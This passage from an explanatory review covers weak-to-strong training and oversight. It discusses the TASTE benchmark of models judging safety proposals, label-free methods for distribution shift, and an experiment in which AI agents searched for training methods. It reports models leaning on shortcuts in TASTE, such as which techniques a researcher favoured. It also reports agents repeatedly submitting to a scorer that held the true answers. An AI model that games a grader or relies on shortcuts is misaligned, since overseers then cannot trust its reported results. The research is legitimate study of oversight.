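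That difference is modest next to the failures in GENIES, but the usual theory gives no reason to expect it. Both models learn from the same source pairs and face the same targets, so any distance computed from the text alone is identical for both. Their training accuracy is also nearly identical, and with enough capacity and data both methods can represent the same preferences. They differ in how they compute the reward, either from a single head on the network's final features or from the probabilities of every token in the response, and so in which of the rules that fit the source they learn. The result favours the separate reward model for work far from the labels, although five datasets are a small basis for a general rule.

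### Judging safety research

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, tests overseers in a domain with barely enough labels for a test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Baig and colleagues assigned four researchers to each of 45 prompts. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion with a partner, for a total of about 90 hours of expert time. After filtering, the benchmark has 92 pairs, or roughly one per hour of that time.

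Even these labels are opinions, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worthwhile. When the researchers disagreed, the most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21% of disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from one person misreading the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can't settle what future AI systems will be like, and two researchers who agree about that may both be wrong.

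In August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%. On 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Only the best model, Fable 5, scored above that range, by a narrow margin, and the best of 19 independent guessers would also be expected to score about 60%. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 was not just lucky. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

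Comparing the models with the experts' estimated 77% is not quite fair, because the experts had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores and the models had no such chance. But too little deliberation does not fully explain the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also did worst when both proposals answered the same prompt. Under the rubric, neither the models nor the researchers were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models' written justifications relied on this in 42% of same-prompt cases, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

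Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different prompts, which leaves only about four right among the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs, so the evidence is weak, but it fits what GENIES would predict. In most of these models' training data, a response that answers the question is better than one that doesn't. In TASTE, the better response can be the one that doesn't answer the question, and the models seem to keep preferring the one that does, despite the written instruction.

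Baig and colleagues tested whether a few labels from the domain would help by putting examples of the researchers' judgments in the prompt. The examples helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' justifications often showed them using shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. No large set of such judgments exists to train a model on, so the models' capability on this task, in the GENIES sense, is unknown.

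### General capability as a predictor

TASTE gives little support for using the strongest available model as the overseer when a developer has no labels. Baig and colleagues tested several models, including leading systems from several companies, and all but Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing.

One small benchmark can't show that general ability is irrelevant. With a ten-point margin of error and nearly all models close to 50%, even a real relationship would be hard to see. A strong model may also sometimes disagree with ten researchers because the researchers are wrong, and it would get no credit for that on TASTE. Still, most of these generally strong models did not predict experienced researchers' preferences measurably better than chance, so general strength alone is not good evidence that a model can stand in for those researchers.

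Models do much better at a related skill that a program can score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model plans each experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the result counts toward a score on one of eight research problems. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed less than half the computing power to match the best attempt from 24 human experts, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

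TasteVal and TASTE do not establish that research judgment fails to transfer from checkable problems to uncheckable ones. TasteVal fixes the problem and measures progress on it, while TASTE tests judgment about which problem and approach are worth pursuing, and Baig and colleagues tested Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. The two results do show that a developer cannot use superhuman scores at running experiments to determine whether a model can judge proposals, even though both skills are called research taste.

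The gap also appears in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can rank models by average ability across its benchmarks, but to evaluate them on a particular task outside those benchmarks, a developer has to collect at least a few trusted judgments. In safety research, that currently takes about an hour of expert time for each usable pair.

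## Weak-to-strong experiments in which the domain changes

Most theories of weak-to-strong training assume that the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. An overseer of advanced AI would often have to label different data, because its own training labels come from easier or more familiar work. The domain can change either before or after the supervisor labels the student's training data. In the first design, a reward model trained on English pairs might label Korean pairs for a stronger student that will then work in Korean, and the change of domain makes the labels less accurate. In the second, the supervisor and the student might both learn from English pairs, so the change doesn't affect the labels, but the student then has to apply what it learned to judging Korean pairs.

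### A supervisor that labels unfamiliar data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested the first design on photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the student was a stronger network called DINO. On undistorted photographs, the student recovered 74% of the accuracy gap between its supervisor and a student trained on true labels. The researchers then distorted the photographs in 19 ways, such as adding noise, blur or fog. AlexNet, trained only on undistorted photographs, labelled the distorted ones, and the student learned from those labels. The student ended up less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 distortions.

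The figure of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The standard AlexNet produced 6 failures, and copies with a retrained last layer produced 14. In both versions, the student fell less than two points below its supervisor. It fell further short of the accuracy it could reach with true labels. On images with Gaussian noise, that accuracy was 40%, but the student stayed near its supervisor's 5%.

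The supervisor's accuracy on the distorted images predicted these results well. With the standard AlexNet as supervisor, the rank correlation between its accuracy and the share of the gap recovered was 0.83 across the 19 distortions. The student recovered 44% of the gap where AlexNet was 46% accurate, 6% where it was 29% accurate, and nothing on the four distortions where it was below 9%. A developer could try to forecast the share recovered by estimating the supervisor's accuracy from agreement or confidence, since those methods work fairly well on distorted images.

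Jeon and colleagues define the size of a shift as the rise in a model's error from the old domain to the new one. Measuring that rise requires true labels from the new domain, so this measure cannot be used as a forecast where those labels are missing. They mention divergences between the two domains' distributions as an alternative.

The disagreement theorem of Charikar and colleagues would have predicted an improvement here, because it does not depend on the supervisor's training domain. The comparison is loose, since the theorem concerns squared error rather than accuracy. However, its assumption that the student can represent the truth clearly fails. Even when trained on true labels, the student was only 31% to 60% accurate on the distorted images. The expansion theory fits the pattern better, since few similar inputs have correct labels when the supervisor is wrong 95% of the time.

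### Learning which supervisor to trust

Supervisors that do equally well at home can differ a lot in a new domain. Jeon and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts, and all of them scored within about two points of one another on familiar data. On unfamiliar data their accuracies spread out. Their method, RAVEN, tries to find the better ones without true labels:

1. Train the student only on examples where all the supervisors give the same answer, with equal weight on each supervisor.
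2. Move on to all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the label.
3. After every batch, adjust the student to fit the labels better, and adjust the weights so that the labels fit the student better.

Suppose three supervisors each start with a weight of one third, and the student's average penalties for predicting their answers are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the update subtracts a tenth of each penalty from that supervisor's weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31. If the penalties stay in this order, nearly all the weight ends up on the first supervisor.

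The table gives accuracies for five of their shifts, with three supervisors for each ensemble.

| Shift | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Equal weights | RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
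| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Medical exams, India to the US | 25.7% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |

RAVEN did best in every row of the table, and on the distorted photographs it cut the number of failures from 14 to 2. On the three image shifts, ordinary training recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap, weighting the three supervisors equally recovered 10.4%, and RAVEN recovered 16.1%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having three supervisors. The remaining gaps are large, except on the reviews, where the gap was only four points to begin with.

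By the end of training, RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate in the new domain. On average, it did slightly better than training on the best supervisor alone, which a developer could not have identified without labels. The supervisors' accuracies varied more in the runs where RAVEN gave the highest weight to a less accurate supervisor, so its mistakes tended to come when the choice of supervisor mattered more.

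RAVEN could favour biased reward models. It gives more weight to whichever supervisor most resembles the student, and the student starts out imitating the average supervisor. The theoretical argument for RAVEN assumes that this average resembles the most accurate supervisor. If two of three reward models give higher scores to longer answers and the third scores quality, the average resembles the biased pair, and RAVEN would shift weight toward them. Starting with examples on which all three agree wouldn't fix this, because in many of those examples the better answer is also the longer one. Jeon and colleagues also note that supervisors that differ only in their random starts may not capture the diversity of human annotators.

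### Helpfulness supervisors that label harmlessness

Results on preference data were less clear. Jeon and colleagues trained small Qwen models on pairs of replies compared for helpfulness, then used them to label pairs for harmlessness. They trained a larger Qwen model on these labels with DPO, and GPT-4o judged its replies. The change from helpfulness to harmlessness is partly a concept shift, because the more helpful reply can also be the more harmful one.

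| Supervisors trained on | Supervisor's win rate | Ordinary student | RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 59.82% | 61.38% | 64.04% | 66.98% |
| Harmlessness | 59.82% | 61.49% | 63.60% | 66.98% |

Ordinary training recovered 21.8% of the gap with the shift and 23.3% without it. This is only weak evidence that the shift did little harm, because the students trained with the shift had three times as much training data, which could have hidden the harm. The gains behind these percentages are also only 1.56 and 1.67 points, while each win rate, measured on 1,000 test prompts, has a margin of error of about three points.

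The two rows have the same supervisor win rate and the same ceiling, to two decimal places. That would be a strange coincidence, because the supervisors learned from different labels and the students had different amounts of data. If the researchers used one set of reference values for both rows, one of the two percentages has the wrong baseline. Either way, we can't use the comparison to measure how much harm the shift did.

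RAVEN's gain of 2.7 points over ordinary training under the shift is more promising, though still within the noise. The preference version of RAVEN also makes the DPO loss depend on the supervisors' confidence, which may account for some of the gain. A second preference shift, from rating summaries to rating how human a chatbot sounds, had a wider gap to close. The supervisor's win rate there was 57.5%, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary student, 70.4% for RAVEN and 83.0% for a student trained on true labels.

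### A forecast from group proportions

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) develop a theory that covers supervisors labeling a different mix of data from the one they were trained on. For example, a classifier might have to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts, but a minority of the animals have an unusual background. The share of this minority, η, can differ between the supervisor's training data, the data it labels for the student, and the test data.

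In the simplest case, the student has plenty of weakly labelled data and its representation of the background is unrelated to the supervisor's. Apart from a common factor, the two models' errors are then

supervisor: p + m · (η_test − η_supervisor)²

student: 1 + m · (η_student − η_supervisor)²

Here p is one more than the number of background features mixed into the supervisor's representation, and m measures how clearly the two groups differ. If p = 2, m = 20, the supervisor is trained on 40% unusual cases and the test has 50%, then the supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2. If the student's data also has 40% unusual cases, its error is 1, less than half the supervisor's. If the student's data has only 10%, its error is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8, which is higher than the supervisor's.

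This happens because the supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so its errors depend on the background. A student with unrelated background features can copy only the average error over the examples it sees, not how the error varies with the background. That average tends to be larger when the mix of backgrounds is unlike the one the supervisor learned from.

The theory implies that if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, giving the student balanced data can reduce its gain over the supervisor. Liu and colleagues tested this on four image collections in which the minority made up 5% or less of the original training data. The student beat its supervisor on all four when its images had the same imbalance as the supervisor's, but the gain shrank as the student's images became more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a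 loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

This record is better than that of the classical bounds. The squared difference in η acts as a divergence, and it worked because the researchers already knew which feature of the data had shifted. A developer with mixed English and Korean data could count the Korean pairs and match the two proportions. Counting is harder when membership in the minority depends on the right answer, as with pairs in which the longer response is worse, because finding those pairs requires labels. The theory also assumes that the correct labelling rule is the same for every group, so it does not cover concept shift.

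### Training on one preference dataset and judging another

Le and colleagues ran the main study of the second design, in which supervisor and student learn in one domain and the test takes place in another. They used three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences. In each dataset, a small reward model learned from half of the labelled training data and relabelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category. With two model families, Llama and Qwen, this gave 24 transfers between datasets.

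The student's advantage over its supervisor generally held up when the domain changed. The ordinary student was ahead in 22 of the 24 transfers, by 2.4 points on average, compared with 1.2 points in the domain it was trained on. The advantage did shrink in some transfers. For example, a Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback but by only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

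Liu and colleagues' formulas predict this pattern. If the supervisor and the student learn from the same mix of two groups, the supervisor's error grows as the test mix moves away from it, while the student's grows less or not at all, so the student's lead widens. The match is only suggestive, because preference datasets differ in much more than the proportions of two groups. The disagreement theorem makes no prediction here, because nobody has fitted the student to the supervisor in the new domain.

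What suffered was the level of accuracy, as these five transfers show.

| Source → target | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Strong model, true source labels | Strong model, true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful (Llama) | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful (Qwen) | 59.4% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 (Llama) | 64.5% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
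| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL (Llama) | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 91.1% |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF (Llama) | 93.6% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 89.3% |

The student in the first row was 75.7% accurate on HelpSteer3, its source dataset, but did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The classical bound does not rule this out. If no model of this kind can beat the models trained on each dataset's true labels, the joint error λ is at least 0.21 + 0.27 = 0.48. Adding the student's source error of 0.24 brings the bound on target error to at least 0.72, before adding the divergence term.

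The last two rows are harder to explain with the theory. Students trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and on RAIL had almost the same error on their own domains, 9% and 10%, and the divergence and λ are the same in both directions. The classical bound is therefore nearly the same for both transfers, but the error was 21% from PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL and 4% from RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, students trained on RAIL labels even beat those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels, so a change of domain can also help.

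These results also allow a small test of ways to choose a source. Each of the six targets has two candidate sources, which makes 12 choices across the two model families. Picking the student with the higher accuracy on its own dataset is right 8 times, compared with 6 expected from guessing. Copying the best choice from the other model family is right 10 times, because the two families agree on the best source for five of the six targets. For the sixth, the two sources differ by only 0.1 points in the Qwen results. How well a transfer works seems to depend more on the pair of datasets than on the model, as in GENIES, but choosing a source this way again requires target labels.

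### Splitting the loss between weak labels and the domain

Le and colleagues measured how far each student fell short of a strong model trained on the target's true labels, and split this shortfall in two:

shortfall = (true target labels − true source labels) + (true source labels − weak source labels)

Each term is the target accuracy of a strong model trained on those labels. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by changing the domain, even with perfect supervision. The second is the further loss from using a weak supervisor. For the Llama student moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the 18.2-point shortfall consists of 11.7 points from the domain change and 6.6 from the weak labels (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

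Across all 24 transfers, the average shortfall was 6.37 points, of which 5.22 came from the change of domain and 1.15 from the weak labels. About four fifths of the shortfall would therefore have remained if every source label had been correct. Weak labels also reduced performance by about one point within the source domain, so on average the two losses added together without making each other worse. The categories differed mainly in the loss from changing the domain, which was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, while the losses from weak labels were 1.3 and 1.0 points, respectively.

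This suggests that better supervision in the source domain would have helped little, and that work on transfer deserves more of a developer's effort. But the share of the error due to weak supervision depends on the experiment. The weak supervisors here were only 2.2 points less accurate in the source domain than strong models trained on true labels, so their labels could do little harm. For some, the gap was so small that the share of it recovered became meaningless, with values above 1,000%. A much weaker supervisor would account for more of the error.

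The split also can't be applied to a supervisor that labels unfamiliar data. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment with wildlife photographs, the student was trained and tested on images from the same new cameras. Its accuracy was 94.8% with true labels and 46.8% with weak labels, so the whole 48-point loss came from the labels. The weak labels were that bad at least partly because the supervisor had not been trained on photographs from those cameras. A human who has to judge unfamiliar work is in the supervisor's position, and the 1.15 points offer no reassurance about that case.

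Le and colleagues stress that their datasets differ in several ways at once, so the 5.22-point loss from changing domains cannot be attributed to one kind of shift. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens and preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels come from simple human choices in Anthropic Helpful, graded judgments by several annotators in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The loss therefore reflects both unfamiliar text and a changed standard of judgment. More varied source text might reduce the loss from unfamiliar text, but reducing the rest would require information about the target domain's standard.

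### Keeping the student close to its pretrained self

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal representation toward features that matter only there. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + 0.0001 × (average squared distance between the two models' final-layer vectors)

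They chose the factor of 0.0001 based on accuracy on HelpSteer3's validation data and used it everywhere, so a developer without target labels could have done the same. ANCHOR cut the average shortfall outside the source domain from 6.37 to 5.45 points and beat ordinary training in at least 17 of the 24 transfers. For the Llama student transferred from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. In another test, reward models had to pick the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. Those trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR picked it 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for ordinary training.

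In the published split, ANCHOR lowers the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The loss due to the domain is 5.22 points for every method, because it is calculated from models trained on true labels without ANCHOR. Training on true labels with ANCHOR would show whether the penalty also helps a well-supervised model to transfer, as the explanation about representations implies.

ANCHOR sometimes fails. For a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below the weak supervisor. Le and colleagues tried other penalty strengths and layers, but none fixed this. Training on true HelpSteer3 labels gave only 58.4%, also below the supervisor. Learning more faithfully from the source is unlikely to help much when its true labels help so little.

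A rival method, SEAM, lets the strong model write the reasons for a label before the weak model makes the final choice. It had the largest average shortfall but the best result in 7 of the 24 transfers. With Llama and HelpSteer3, it scored 10 points above the supervisor on Anthropic Helpful but 16 points below it on HelpSteer3 itself, so a developer who could see only the HelpSteer3 score would have rejected it.

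### Methods found by AI agents

In more recent work on a similar task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI agents searched for better training methods (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student learned from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preferences, and the tests also included two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

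The result shows that a strong model can get nearly everything from a weak supervisor's labels, even when part of the test comes from other datasets. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring program that held the true answers, including those for the outside benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that a developer without labels could find the method. The 97% also combines results on familiar and unfamiliar test data, so it can't be split the way Le and colleagues split their losses.

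The researchers then tested whether the methods themselves transfer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy use of the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code.

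One of the leading methods was also tested on Anthropic's production systems, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student and helpfulness preferences as the data. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. In most pairs of responses, the untrained model preferred one only slightly, which wasn't enough to correct the supervisor's labels. A developer could measure the strength of these preferences before training and without labels, and so might have foreseen at least this failure.

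Transfer can also go well with no special attention to the new domain. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong model learned mathematics from a small specialist. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the specialist's 51.8%. An ordinary version of the same training reached 54.4%. On a test of following instructions, each version changed the score by less than a point, one up and one down. The student in this study answers questions rather than judging other models' answers, so it may simply have learned to reason more carefully. That skill is useful in science as well as mathematics, whereas a preference for one dataset's idea of a helpful reply has no such general use.
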